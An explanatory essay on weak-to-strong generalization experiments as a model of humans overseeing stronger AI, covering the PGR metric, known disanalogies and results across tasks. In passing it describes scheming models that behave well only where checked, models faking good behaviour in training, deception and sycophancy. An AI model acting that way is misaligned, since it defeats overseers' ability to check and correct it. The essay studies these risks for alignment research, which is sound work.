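# How to design weak-to-strong experiments that reflect the real problem of overseeing stronger AI

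## What is the weak-to-strong problem, and how is it turned into an experiment?

Weak-to-strong generalization happens when an AI model learns from the partly wrong answers of a less capable supervisor and becomes more accurate than that supervisor. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend, study it because they expect that people will have to train and oversee systems whose work they cannot reliably judge. In the usual experiment, a small language model stands in for the human supervisors and a large one for the system they oversee. A team at OpenAI introduced this experiment in December 2023, and alignment researchers still use it in much the same form.

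### Work that outruns its reviewers

Computer code is the clearest example. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, used Anthropic's model Claude to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code into the programming language Rust. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that this took 11 days and added 1,009,272 lines. That is more than 90,000 lines a day, far more than one person can read carefully. Sumner, who works at Anthropic, looked through the output for problems, had separate copies of Claude look for bugs in the changes, and ran Bun's existing test suite, which makes about a million automatic checks. The rewrite still introduced 19 known bugs, which the team has since fixed.

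Bun's tests could do this job because an older version of the program had already defined the right behaviour, but new software has no older version. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), the OpenAI paper that introduced the experiment, describes a hypothetical assistant, more capable than any person, that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. The user can't follow the code but must still decide whether it does what they asked and whether it is safe to run.

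Software teams already face some of this problem. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, AI systems that write code and run commands on a developer's behalf. In this volunteer sample, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with what the agents wrote, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at one company as AI came to write most of its code. The share of code changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. The share of changes that developers later undid did not rise, which the researchers take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though they warn that this measure misses many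 defects.

Most of these figures describe a shortage of time, which a company could in principle fix by adding reviewers or slowing down. The weak-to-strong problem arises when a reviewer would give the wrong verdict even with unlimited time. The 51% who struggle with plausible-looking code are a closer example of this than the 69% who cannot keep up.

### Why approval makes an unreliable teacher

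The reviewer's verdict matters beyond the one piece of code, because developers train models on such verdicts. A language model starts as a base model, a network trained to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. It can continue almost any document, but it does not readily follow instructions. Developers turn it into an assistant by fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller set of examples chosen to change its behavior.

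One common form of fine-tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People look at two responses to the same request and pick the better one. Developers then train a reward model to predict these choices. The reward model gives each response a score *r*, and the gap between two scores becomes a probability:

P(people prefer B to A) = σ(*r*(B) − *r*(A)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

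Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Finally, developers train the assistant to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. People therefore don't have to judge every response, but everything the reward model has learned comes from the responses they did judge.

Suppose the reviewers prefer a program with a security hole they could not see. The training data then records the faulty program as the better answer. Such mistakes are concentrated in the code that is hardest to understand. The reward model could learn to score code by whether it is safe or by whether it would look safe to the reviewers. These rules give the same scores on simple code but different scores on difficult code, where the labels better fit the wrong rule, looking safe.

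Burns and colleagues are nevertheless hopeful. They argue that a model that can write complicated code should already have some grasp of whether a given program does what the user wanted. If so, the labels only have to show the model which of the many things it can tell about a program the supervisor is asking for, without teaching it how to judge them. Researchers call this elicitation, which means getting a model to use knowledge or ability it already has. OpenAI's announcement, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), describes the idea in the same terms for general readers.

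Suppose a manager who reads hardly any French shows a native speaker a few hundred translations from French, each marked good or bad, with perhaps a fifth of the marks wrong. The speaker will probably realize that the marks are meant to measure accuracy, and will judge the next translation better than the manager could. But the speaker may also notice that the manager tends to mark long sentences as bad, and start doing the same. It is hard to settle by argument which of these lessons a language model would learn from the marks. The assumption that a model able to write something can also judge it, and will give that judgment after fine-tuning, rests on intuition.

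Other work tries to improve the labels themselves, for instance by having other models point out flaws before a person decides. Burns and colleagues reserve the term "scalable oversight" for this work and treat it as a complement to their own approach, which is to take the flawed labels as given and study what a strong model learns from them. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) uses the term more broadly, for the whole problem of aligning models smarter than people, including weak-to-strong training.

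### The experiment step by step

If nobody can judge the strong model's answers, a direct test can't show whether a training method works. Burns and colleagues instead study a version of the problem at a lower level of capability. They pick tasks for which people already have the right answers, and use a supervisor too weak to find those answers reliably.

In one of their tasks, the model must judge whether a proposed answer to a school-level science question is correct.

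1. The researchers split the training examples in half. Examples that share a question or a premise stay together, so that nothing from one half gives away an answer in the other.
2. They fine-tune a small model on the first half, using the ground truth, that is, the answers they treat as correct. This model is the weak supervisor.
3. The weak supervisor judges every example in the second half. Its verdicts, right and wrong alike, are the weak labels.
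4. They fine-tune a large base model on the second half with the weak labels. This is the strong student, and its training never includes the ground truth.
5. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the same large model on ground truth. Its score is the strong ceiling, an estimate of how well the large model can do the task when nothing is wrong with its labels.
6. All three models take the same test on examples kept out of training, and the researchers mark their answers against the ground truth.

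Step 1 splits the data because models usually do better on examples they have trained on. A supervisor that labelled its own training set would therefore look more competent than it is. For the science questions, the weak labels are probabilities rather than right-or-wrong labels. If the supervisor gives an answer a 70% chance of being correct, the student trains on that 70%, which preserves some of the supervisor's uncertainty.

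Burns and colleagues also applied this recipe to chess puzzles, where the label is a move, and to the human comparisons that OpenAI had collected to train reward models for ChatGPT. For the comparisons, a small reward model learns from half of the human choices and predicts the rest, and a large reward model trains on those predictions. The experiment measures how often the large reward model agrees with people, but does not use that model to train an assistant.

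The experiment uses ground truth to create the supervisor, train the ceiling and mark the test, but nobody would have ground truth in the situation it imitates. Burns and colleagues accept this so that they can measure results, and acknowledge that they checked students against ground truth many times while developing their methods. Repeated checking can fit a method to the answers even if no model trains on them. As a precaution, they set aside their largest model, GPT-4, and about half of the language tasks during development. The research group EleutherAI, which repeated the experiment with openly available models, decided when to stop training the student by using a further set of examples that also had weak labels. Stopping when the student scored best on ground truth would have given it help that no real supervisor could offer.

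Much of the design's appeal is practical. It needs no human labellers and works with any pair of models and any task that has an answer key, so a small team can test an idea quickly.

### Performance gap recovered

Three test scores come out of the procedure, and researchers usually combine them into one number, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student score − weak score) / (strong ceiling − weak score)

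Take invented figures for a test of 1,000 questions. The weak supervisor gets 600 right (60%), the strong student 750 (75%) and the strong ceiling 900 (90%). The gap between supervisor and ceiling is 30 percentage points, and the student has closed 15 of them:

PGR = (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 15 / 30 = 0.5

A student that reproduced the supervisor's verdict on every question would also score 60%, for a PGR of 0. EleutherAI points out that this student would have done exactly what its training rewarded, since fine-tuning pushes it to match the labels, including the mistakes. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, plain training on weak labels should lead to this perfect imitation. The student can therefore achieve a PGR above 0 only if it sometimes departs from its labels and those departures are improvements more often than not.

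At the other extreme, the student scores 90% and the PGR is 1. The student then does as well as if every label had been right, which is what full elicitation would look like. The PGR can also fall below 0 or rise above 1. A student that scored 54% would have a PGR of −0.2 because it does the task worse than its supervisor. A PGR of 0 doesn't prove that the student is imitating its supervisor, because it can make just as many mistakes on different questions. Burns and colleagues therefore also measure how often the student and supervisor give the same answer.

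### What the experiment is meant to be about

Nobody needs a new way to mark science quizzes. Burns and colleagues want eventually to draw out judgements on which the safe use of a very capable model would depend, and they name four:

- **Safety:** does something an AI system does put people's lives or well-being at serious risk?
- **Honesty:** is a given statement true or false?
- **Instruction following:** does the system's behaviour faithfully carry out what the user asked?
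- **Code security:** does a piece of code contain serious vulnerabilities or deliberate backdoors, and is it safe to run?

The paper's wording under honesty is looser than its definition elsewhere of an honest model as one that reports what it believes. The two are equivalent only when the model's beliefs are correct.

They describe two uses for such a judgement from a strong model. Ideally, it is robust enough to serve as a reward model, so that developers can train other systems against it. If it isn't, people could consult the model by hand as an "oracle" and use its answers to work towards something more robust. The first use requires more robustness because a system in training will tend to find whatever errors its reward model still has.

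None of these four judgements has a large, trustworthy answer key at the difficulty that matters, so every experiment substitutes something else, and the substitute determines what a PGR measures. Wen, Qiu and colleagues explain how they chose theirs in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical report behind Anthropic's 2026 article. Their supervisor has half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and their student has four billion. They picked this pair because there was a wide gap between the two models, the small one did better than guessing, and both were quick to train. Only the first two reasons relate to the oversight problem.

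One of Wen and colleagues' tasks is to say whether a solution to a programming problem is correct. For this task, they also balanced correct and incorrect solutions at every level of difficulty. If most solutions to the hard problems had been wrong, a student could have raised its score by answering "incorrect" whenever a problem looked hard, without judging any code. A PGR of 0.5 could then have come largely from recognising hard problems.

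## What makes an experiment faithful to the real oversight problem?

Wen and colleagues balanced correct and incorrect programs, which removed one shortcut. Every weak-to-strong experiment involves many such choices, and researchers need a way to tell which ones affect what they can conclude about people overseeing stronger systems. Burns and colleagues suggest testing whether a setup is "analogous", meaning that its results do not rely on assumptions that will break down in the future, so results today are likely to be qualitatively similar to results later.

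Researchers hope that the qualitative findings of these experiments will carry over to the real problem. A training method that beats its rivals today should still beat them, and a method that fails should fail for the same reason. The exact numbers aren't expected to carry over, so a PGR of 0.5 on science questions needn't predict the same figure for people judging a superhuman programmer's code. The setup doesn't have to look like the real thing. A small language model is an odd stand-in for a person, but this matters only if the result depends on the differences between them.

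Jan Leike, a co-author of the paper, writes in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* that the team eventually wants to use people as the supervisors. *Is weak to strong generalization an alignment technique* treats the whole experiment as a model of the oversight problem, useful for developing methods. If so, a high PGR is useful only when the method that produced it would also work with people doing the labelling.

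### Studying a problem that has not arrived yet

Most machine learning researchers can test their methods on the problem they want to solve, but alignment researchers have to prepare for systems that do not exist yet. Burns and colleagues think a single failure with such a system could be catastrophic. They recommend six practices but do not claim that these are a complete answer.

Researchers should make their setups increasingly similar to the real oversight problem and record every remaining difference that could change the result. They should also list the assumptions behind each finding, including the tacit ones. Anyone can then check which old findings a new kind of model undermines.

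Sensitivity analysis goes further by changing an assumption and rerunning the experiment. For example, a team can keep the supervisor's error rate fixed and change which labels are wrong. When Burns and colleagues tried this, the PGR varied widely, so a finding from one pattern of mistakes may not hold for another. Researchers can do this without knowing what future models will be like, and a finding that holds under many different sets of assumptions is more likely to hold under the true one. To check the use of small models as supervisors more directly, the paper also proposes letting third-grade children, aged eight or nine, supervise a strong model and seeing whether the results look similar.

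The fourth practice is to avoid techniques that will probably stop working on superhuman models. Burns and colleagues are wary of prompting, in which a researcher shows the model a few worked examples and lets it continue the text. They suspect that prompting leads a model to write what a person might plausibly have written, which helps only while people know the answer. They think fine-tuning is more likely to bring out the model's knowledge, however it was acquired. They present this as an intuition.

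They also want findings to be of some use today. One milestone they give is aligning GPT-4 to follow instructions with supervision only from a GPT-3-level model. If weak-to-strong experiments never helped with existing models, that would be a sign that the research was on the wrong track. But they warn that alignment researchers commonly make the opposite mistake of pursuing immediate usefulness at the expense of faithfulness. For example, a company with a mediocre reward model could pay experts to relabel the hardest 5% of its data. This would improve the reward model, but the company would learn nothing about the case where no expert can supply the labels.

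The last practice is to revise the setup and recheck old findings as researchers learn what advanced models are like. Burns and colleagues built their setup around pretrained language models because these were the dominant kind in 2023.

### The known disanalogies

Burns and colleagues identify pretraining leakage and imitation saliency as the main disanalogies in their setup, and describe several simplifications they hope others will remove. A disanalogy makes the result too optimistic if the student does better in the experiment than it would in the real situation, and too pessimistic if it does worse.

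| Disanalogy | What the experiment has | What the real problem has | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining leakage | Tasks the student has probably met in its training text, along with people doing them well | Judgements that may appear nowhere in the training text, because no person could make them | Flatters |
| Imitation saliency | A student with little practice at predicting what a small model would say | A student that has read a vast amount of human writing and can readily predict what a person would say | Flatters |
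| Error type | The mistakes of a small network | The mistakes of people judging work that is beyond them | Unknown; flatters if people's mistakes are easier to learn |
| Yes/no labels | Usually one verdict per example | Open-ended work, such as large programs and research plans | Probably flatters |
| Ground truth at hand | An answer key that researchers can use to compare methods | No answer key | Flatters |
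| No optimization against the trained model | A fixed set of test questions | Another model in training, which tends to find whatever errors the student makes | Flatters |
| Cooperative student | A base model that researchers assume has no reason to hide what it knows | Possibly a model with aims of its own, which behaves well only where it expects a check | Flatters |
| Unaided supervisor | A model that labels every example alone | People who can consult AI critics and skip examples they are unsure of | Understates |

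Leakage and imitation saliency both arise because the student learned from human writing. In the experiment, people perform better than the supervisor, so a student that falls back on what people would say will tend to improve on the supervisor's labels. In the real problem, people are the supervisors, so the same habit could keep the student from surpassing them.

It is harder to tell which way error type biases the results. That depends on how regular people's mistakes would be on work they can't follow, since a student picks up regular mistakes more easily than random ones. The effect of using yes/no labels is also less clear than it looks. A single verdict is easy to learn and grade, while a long program can be right in one respect and dangerous in another. But an open-ended demonstration tells the student more about what the supervisor wants than one word does.

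The unaided supervisor is the only entry that makes the experiment harder than reality. *Scalable oversight and weak to strong generalization* (Radhakrishnan et al., 2023) describes a method in which a person reads a model's criticisms of two responses, chooses one of the responses and states how confident they are. The reward model then trains only on the confident choices. The original experiment could not have used this method because a GPT-2-level supervisor is far too weak to make use of criticisms. The paper recommends that anyone testing a method for learning from weak labels also compare it with methods for improving the labels.

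Because most of these differences make the experiment easier than the real problem, failures are more informative than successes. A method that recovers little of the performance gap with a cooperative student, a familiar task and no optimization will probably not do better without those advantages. For example, plain training on weak labels did badly on the ChatGPT comparisons, so Burns and colleagues expect ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback to scale poorly to superhuman models. This inference could still be wrong, since a supervisor with good AI assistance might supply much better labels.

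### Assumptions behind the plan

A weak-to-strong experiment also depends on the assumptions of the alignment plan it supports. Burns and colleagues want to align the first model that can do alignment research by itself, and then have it work out how to align far stronger models. They list the plan's assumptions and say that researchers should test them or prepare for them to be wrong.

One assumption is that the first models able to automate alignment research might be only moderately superhuman, so the method would have to bridge a gap of, say, at most four orders of magnitude (a factor of 10,000) in effective compute. Effective compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, with better algorithms counted as extra calculation. The models in the 2023 experiments spanned seven orders of magnitude (a factor of ten million), so some of the pairs were further apart than the plan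 requires. It is less clear where a human supervisor belongs on this scale. The paper also assumes that progress will be gradual enough for people to use these moderately superhuman models before much stronger ones arrive.

Leike, who now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, still favours a plan of this kind. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* quotes him as calling the task of building a trustworthy model that is as good as people at alignment research a "much easier" challenge. Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, agrees in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that researchers should try, but points out that making the automated researcher trustworthy could itself require solving some of the hard problems.

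The choice of student depends most on the assumption that base models have no hidden goals. Burns and colleagues expect these models to be highly intelligent but not to pursue long-term aims, so they would have no motive to fake good behaviour during training. Hubinger's estimates offer some support. In early 2024 he put the chance that pretraining alone would produce catastrophic misalignment at 5–10%, and by November 2025 he had lowered it to 1–5%. He had earlier given a 20–25% chance of catastrophe to reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, and he still considered this the most concerning route.

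An experiment on a base model therefore covers the safer case. That would be enough if the base model already contained the superhuman judgement that people want to elicit, but Burns and colleagues allow that future models may acquire such abilities through reinforcement learning. The harmless base model may then lack that judgement, and the training that adds it may produce a model that is not harmless.

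The plan makes two further assumptions about what the student has learned. First, a concept such as honesty must be natural to the model, in a form that people would endorse if they understood everything the model understands. With science questions this is almost guaranteed, because so much human writing is about which answers are correct. A concept that people apply unreliably is a harder test. Second, the elicited judgement must be robust enough to train other models against, unless a small amount of such training is enough. A test score alone can't show that the judgement is this robust.

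Burns and colleagues assume that a model that does research can be aligned without first settling deep questions about human values. This assumption makes it more reasonable to experiment on tasks with agreed answers.

### Does the analogy leave out the hard part?

Hubinger thinks oversight becomes hard when the overseer cannot obtain ground truth. As long as a person can read a record of what a model did and see what went wrong, developers can fix the fault and check again. In November 2025 he judged that people could still do this. They sometimes wanted AI help with the records, but only because the records were long, not because they were too hard to understand. His view did not soften as models improved. Singh, in *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?*, quotes him saying in 2026 that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

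Hubinger's argument applies fairly strongly to weak-to-strong experiments, although he was not writing about them. Researchers can try ten training methods, score them all against the correct answers, and publish the best. People overseeing a superhuman model would have to choose among the ten without those answers, and a successful experiment does not show that they could identify the best one. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike compares that situation to improving a score on a test "that you can't look at and don't fully trust".

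The same essay also reports that Leike's team spent much of 2025 on difficult tasks that have no clear-cut right answer, and made little progress. Their best guess is that the tasks of this kind for which they had labels did not benefit from reasoning. If that is right, experiments limited to labeled tasks may leave out the feature that makes unlabeled ones hard.

In an August 2026 debate (transcribed by gustaf (2026) in *Transcript*), the AI risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky said he expects aligning superhuman systems to be beyond current human institutions. His opponent Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organization Resolution, signalled strong disagreement. But Irving had told Tom Reed of the 80,000 Hours Podcast in June that he expects a "phase shift" as models pass human intelligence. So someone can be far more hopeful than Yudkowsky and still doubt that a trend measured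 on weaker models will continue in stronger ones.

Burns and colleagues can reply that the alternatives are worse. Earlier researchers mostly worked on theory and toy problems or studied people supervising less capable models. If everyone waits until ground truth is unavailable, they will start learning when nobody can check their results. And once researchers identify a disanalogy, they can often remove it while keeping the correct answers for evaluation. For example, they can give the student mistakes that are easy to copy, or train another model against it.

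Hubinger similarly wants more work on "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately misalign in a known way so that they can tell whether a remedy works. He suspects that the best evidence for the safety of a future training procedure will come from trying it on such models first. So he accepts that an artificial case can be informative, as long as it contains the difficulty in question.

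Radhakrishnan and colleagues see another reason for hope in tasks that are very hard but still have checkable answers. Designing secure cryptography may be as difficult as alignment research, but people are better at judging it because they have put far more work into it. Researchers could supervise a model in such a field without the expert answers and use those answers only to grade the results. They could even test the exact model they intend to deploy, so they would no longer have to generalize from small models to large ones, though they would still have to generalize from one field to another. Radhakrishnan and colleagues expect generalizing across fields to be easier, but they call this an intuition, and Leike's experience with labelled tasks is a reason to doubt it. Researchers could partly test it now by checking whether the methods that work best in one field with an answer key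 also work best in another.

That check would still assume a cooperative student. A scheming model, one that secretly works against its overseers, could behave well in the fields where people can grade its answers and badly in the rest. Radhakrishnan and colleagues therefore want a separate evaluation for scheming, in which an opposing team supplies models built to defeat the method. They do not see how anyone could become confident that weak-to-strong techniques work on scheming models, though they don't consider this fatal to the approach. One commenter on their post expects no such technique could pass the test.

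## Do results on ordinary benchmarks carry over to alignment-relevant tasks?

Radhakrishnan and colleagues want to know whether the methods that work best in one field also work best in another. Burns and colleagues did a small version of that check in 2023, when they ran the same procedure on language questions, chess puzzles and human preferences between chatbot replies. The scores and the best training method changed from task to task. Scores were worst on the preferences, which are the closest of the three to the data developers use to align models.

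### The 2023 results by task

Most of the evidence comes from 22 public datasets that test commonsense reasoning, reading comprehension, sentiment, science knowledge and similar skills, each converted into yes/no judgements with roughly equal numbers of each answer, so that guessing scores about 50%. Plain fine-tuning on weak labels recovered more than 20% of the performance gap even when the supervisor was tiny compared with the student. The share recovered (PGR) rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student, and was often above 50% for the largest students. These figures are medians, and results on individual datasets could be much better or worse.

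In the chess task, a model reads the moves of a game so far and must give the best next move. The supervisor learned from 50,000 puzzles, and the student learned from another 50,000 that the supervisor had labelled. PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. With a given supervisor, larger students recovered less of the gap, whereas on language questions they recovered more. Some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model without any fine-tuning. PGR does not measure that loss because it compares the student only with its supervisor and its ceiling.

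On the ChatGPT preference data, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when the supervisor was not much smaller than the student.

| Task | PGR with plain training | Method that helped most |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | Above 20%, and often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% for small gaps | Passing labels up through models of intermediate size |
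| ChatGPT preferences | About 10%, rarely above 20% | Extra training on the text of the conversations |

The confidence method adds a term to the training objective that rewards the student for being confident in its own answer, even when it differs from the weak label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. But Burns and colleagues' version requires knowing roughly what share of the answers should be "yes", which is practical only when there are few possible answers. In the chess method, a small model labels data for a slightly larger one, which labels data for the next. This improved results on chess, made little difference on language questions and gave no improvement on preferences.

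The change in ranking is a more serious problem than the difference in scores, because researchers hope the ranking of methods will carry over to the real oversight problem. Here the ranking changed between tasks even within one paper and one family of models.

These results don't establish that alignment relevance lowers the score. The headline comparison for preferences used a student at about the level of GPT-3.5, while the other two used GPT-4, and the training schedules differed. Four of the 22 "ordinary" datasets also come from the ETHICS collection, which includes questions such as whether an excuse for ignoring a request is valid. Burns and colleagues hid the dataset names in their charts for confidentiality, so readers can't check whether students did worse on questions about excuses than on science questions.

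### Why were the preferences so hard?

Burns and colleagues found two partial explanations. One is that students learn the supervisor's mistakes. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy on the human choices often rose early in training and then fell, well before it had seen all the data once. Stopping at the best moment raised the PGR by about five percentage points. This helps diagnose the problem but doesn't fix it, because finding the best moment requires the ground truth.

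The other explanation is salience, meaning how strongly the model already represents what the labels are about. A base model has read a great deal about whether scientific statements are true, but it may not have a clear idea of what makes one assistant reply better than another. Burns and colleagues therefore trained the student to predict the text of the conversations and replies, without telling it which replies people preferred. This raised the PGR by 10 to 20 points, even when the ceiling model received the same training. Combined with ideal stopping, it brought the PGR to about 30–40%, similar to the other tasks. However, some of the replies came from people or stronger models, so the student may have learned to perform well from the text itself. They still list the difference between language questions and preferences as an open question.

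Disagreement among labellers is another tempting explanation, but a simple version of it fails. Suppose a fraction ε of the test answers to a yes/no task are wrong at random. A model with true accuracy *a* then gets a measured score of

*a*(1 − ε) + (1 − *a*)ε = ε + (1 − 2ε)*a*.

The differences between supervisor, student and ceiling all shrink by the same factor, 1 − 2ε, which cancels out of the PGR. If a fifth of the test answers are wrong, the scores of 60%, 75% and 90% used earlier to illustrate PGR become 56%, 65% and 74%, and the PGR is still 0.5. Random errors in the test make the estimate less precise but don't lower it. Systematic errors can bias it, because a model can learn them. Errors of either kind in the training data can lower the scores of the supervisor and the ceiling.

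Later work suggests that preferences are not uniquely difficult. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic built tests from chat preferences, mathematics and code, and made sure that models could not solve them from memory of their training text. Most existing methods reached a PGR of only about 0.2 across these tests, although Anthropic's automated researchers later reached 0.97 on the chat data. The models differed from those used in 2023, so the comparison is loose. But preferences may have looked especially hard in 2023 partly because the language datasets were easy.

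### Experiments on safety, law and fairness

In *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning*, Ye, Xiao and Hui (2025) object that earlier experiments used yes/no classification instead of practical alignment tasks. Their own models were small and old. For safety and law, the small version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, supervised the medium version.

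The safety task is to recognize requests that an assistant should not fulfil. Ye and colleagues assembled 6,421 unsafe requests and 5,047 safe ones, using ChatGPT to write safe requests because the existing collections had too few. The supervisor scored 0.725, the student 0.750 and the ceiling 0.863, which gives a PGR of 0.18. When several supervisors voted on each label, the student improved to 0.754 but the PGR fell to 0.17, because the supervision improved slightly more than the student did.

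For toxicity, the models continued a piece of text, and Perspective API, an automatic rating service, scored the continuation. The supervisor averaged 0.259, the student 0.222 and the ceiling 0.200, where lower is better. The student closed 0.037 of the 0.059 gap, a PGR of 0.63. The paper's table gives 0.373, which is the share of the gap that remained. The legal task was to decide whether an excerpt from a privacy policy is relevant to a question about it, and the student again scored between the supervisor and the ceiling.

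Two of these three tasks, including the one on safety, are still yes/no classification, so the pilot changes the subject of the questions more than their form. The safety data may also offer a shortcut, since a model could identify many safe requests by recognizing ChatGPT's style, without assessing whether they were dangerous. The PGRs of 0.18 and 0.63 are about as far apart as the language and preference results of 2023, so "alignment-relevant" seems too broad a category to predict how an experiment will turn out.

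Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Trust*, studied properties that people may want from a model whatever its task. Their main supervisor had 14 million parameters and their student 410 million, both from the open Pythia family. They tested four properties:

- **Fairness:** the model predicts from US census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The measure is the difference between the shares of men and women it predicts to be high earners.
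- **Robustness to style:** the model judges the sentiment of sentences that someone has rewritten, for instance with Shakespearean words.
- **Robustness to attack:** the model does six language tasks on inputs altered to cause mistakes.
- **Privacy:** the model trains on emails from the company Enron, and the researchers measure how much of a passage it can reproduce from the opening words.

A property counted as carrying over only if the student did better than its supervisor and the ceiling did better than the student. In some runs only the supervisor was trained for the property as well as for the task, and in others both the supervisor and the student were.

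| Training | Fairness | Style | Attack | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the task alone | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Supervisor also trained for the property | No | Yes | No | No |
| Both models trained for the property | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A fairer supervisor produced a fairer student, but the student improved on the supervisor only when Pawelczyk and colleagues penalized it directly for treating men and women differently. The penalty used each person's recorded sex, so it gave the student a definition of fairness that the weak labels were supposed to convey. The two kinds of robustness carried over with ordinary training, but both amount to accuracy on difficult inputs, where a larger model has an obvious advantage. Even this result was fragile, because once the researchers had trained the supervisor to resist attacks, raising its accuracy on altered inputs from 71% to 78%, students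 trained on its labels alone could no longer surpass it.

Privacy failed for a different reason. The strong ceiling was no more private than the weak supervisor, because larger models tend to memorize more. PGR requires a ceiling that is better than the supervisor, so there was no gap to recover. With ordinary training, the supervisor reproduced 18% of the tested text and the student 45%. Training both models for privacy reduced these figures to 14% and 26%. Memorization also isn't a judgement that a student could have but fail to express, so privacy is a poor fit for a weak-to-strong experiment even though it can matter for safety.

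Real assistants also need many abilities at once, while most experiments train one at a time. *Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-Capabilities* (Zhou, Shen and Cheng, 2025) used models of 0.5, 1.8, 4 and 7 billion parameters, each but the largest supervising the next size up. Its eight datasets cover mathematics, planning, logic, science and several kinds of commonsense reasoning. A student that learned all eight abilities together did about as well on average as separate students that learned one each, and both approaches beat the supervisors. Giving the student worse labels for one ability barely changed its performance on the others.

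None of the eight datasets is about safety, and three of them are also among the 22 datasets from 2023. The independence of the abilities makes it easier to combine tasks in one experiment, but it also gives less reason to expect good results on science questions to carry over to honesty. Zhou and colleagues varied label quality and did not test whether a high PGR on one ability predicts a high PGR on another, but their results give no reason to assume that it does.

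### Being about safety is different from being hard to oversee

Ye and colleagues chose their tasks by subject. But overseeing stronger AI is hard because the supervisor can't tell good work from bad, and many safety questions don't pose this difficulty. Almost anyone can see, for example, that an assistant should not give instructions for building a bomb. A question unrelated to safety can also be too hard for nearly every human to judge.

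| Task | About safety? | Can a careful person judge it? |
|---|---|---|
| Is this film review positive? | No | Yes |
| Is this an openly harmful request? | Yes | Yes |
| Is this long research-level proof correct? | No | A few experts, with time |
| Does this million-line program contain a backdoor? | Yes | Probably not |

Some evidence suggests that safety questions are often among the easier ones. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) deliberately corrupted the preference labels used to train reward models. On the safety part of a standard test, a reward model trained on clean labels scored 0.897, and models trained on corrupted labels scored between 0.743 and 0.895 unless the labels were completely random. On the hardest chat comparisons, the score was only 0.728 even with clean labels. The researchers suggest that safety preferences carry a clearer signal, which survives mistakes in the labels.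 In that case, even if a student recovers well from bad labels on such data, that might not show how it would cope with a backdoor that its supervisor could not see.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents train small models to stop ten bad behaviours, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (harmful requests in disguise). The agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour, received a score and tried again. For all ten behaviours, the model trained with the top-ranked method did better than the untrained model on a further benchmark that the agents had never seen.

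Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because public benchmarks can score them. They contrast these failures with "hard-to-supervise" tasks, such as drawing out what a model secretly knows, where human judgement is flawed and a researcher's error could go unnoticed. Their agents had no weak supervisor to overcome and received a reliable score after each attempt. The agents' success is good news for reducing known failures, but it is only indirect evidence about weak-to-strong training. Anthropic acknowledges in its summary of the work that success in alignment research is very hard to measure.

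The same kind of failure can be easy or hard to oversee. In this study, deception means stating something that the model knows to be false. A person can catch a two-billion-parameter model misreporting a familiar fact. If a far more capable model misreported the security of code that nobody could follow, that would also count as deception, but nobody would have the correct answers needed to build a benchmark.

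Datasets with ethical labels can also be too easy to show any gap between the models. Suppose a small model judges excuses correctly 90% of the time and the strong ceiling is 92%. On a test of 1,000 questions, each score has a standard error of about one percentage point. A student that scored 91% would have a PGR of 0.5, but a one-point change in its score would move the PGR to 0 or 1. Any dataset can have this problem, but it is easier to overlook when the labels are ethical because the subject sounds difficult.

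Hard tasks with no connection to safety, such as chess, are worth keeping because they can show whether a student outperforms a supervisor that finds the task too difficult. Testing whether the student's idea of honesty or harm is one that people would endorse requires tasks that involve those concepts.

### What is ground truth when people disagree?

A chess puzzle has a best move regardless of what the labeller thinks, whereas the studies above define fairness and toxicity by measures that the researchers chose. These measures give precise numbers, but equal rates of predicted high income may not be what people mean by fairness, and a text with a low Perspective score may still do harm.

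Preference data records only which reply a labeller chose. In the ChatGPT data, the label is 1 if the labeller preferred the second reply and 0 otherwise. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) stresses how little such a label conveys. Both replies may be partly wrong, and the label gives only their order, not the reason. A labeller who picks the more accurate of two rude replies can produce the same label as one who picks the more polite of two inaccurate replies.

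If one labeller wants brevity and another wants detail, no single scale can rank the replies as both of them would. The experiment's ground truth then depends on which labellers happened to see which pairs of replies. Researchers still often write as if one correct scale lay behind labellers' choices. The mathematics in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026), for example, assumes a "human-aligned reward" *r*\*(*x*, *a*), a number between 0 and 1 for each response *a* to a prompt *x*.

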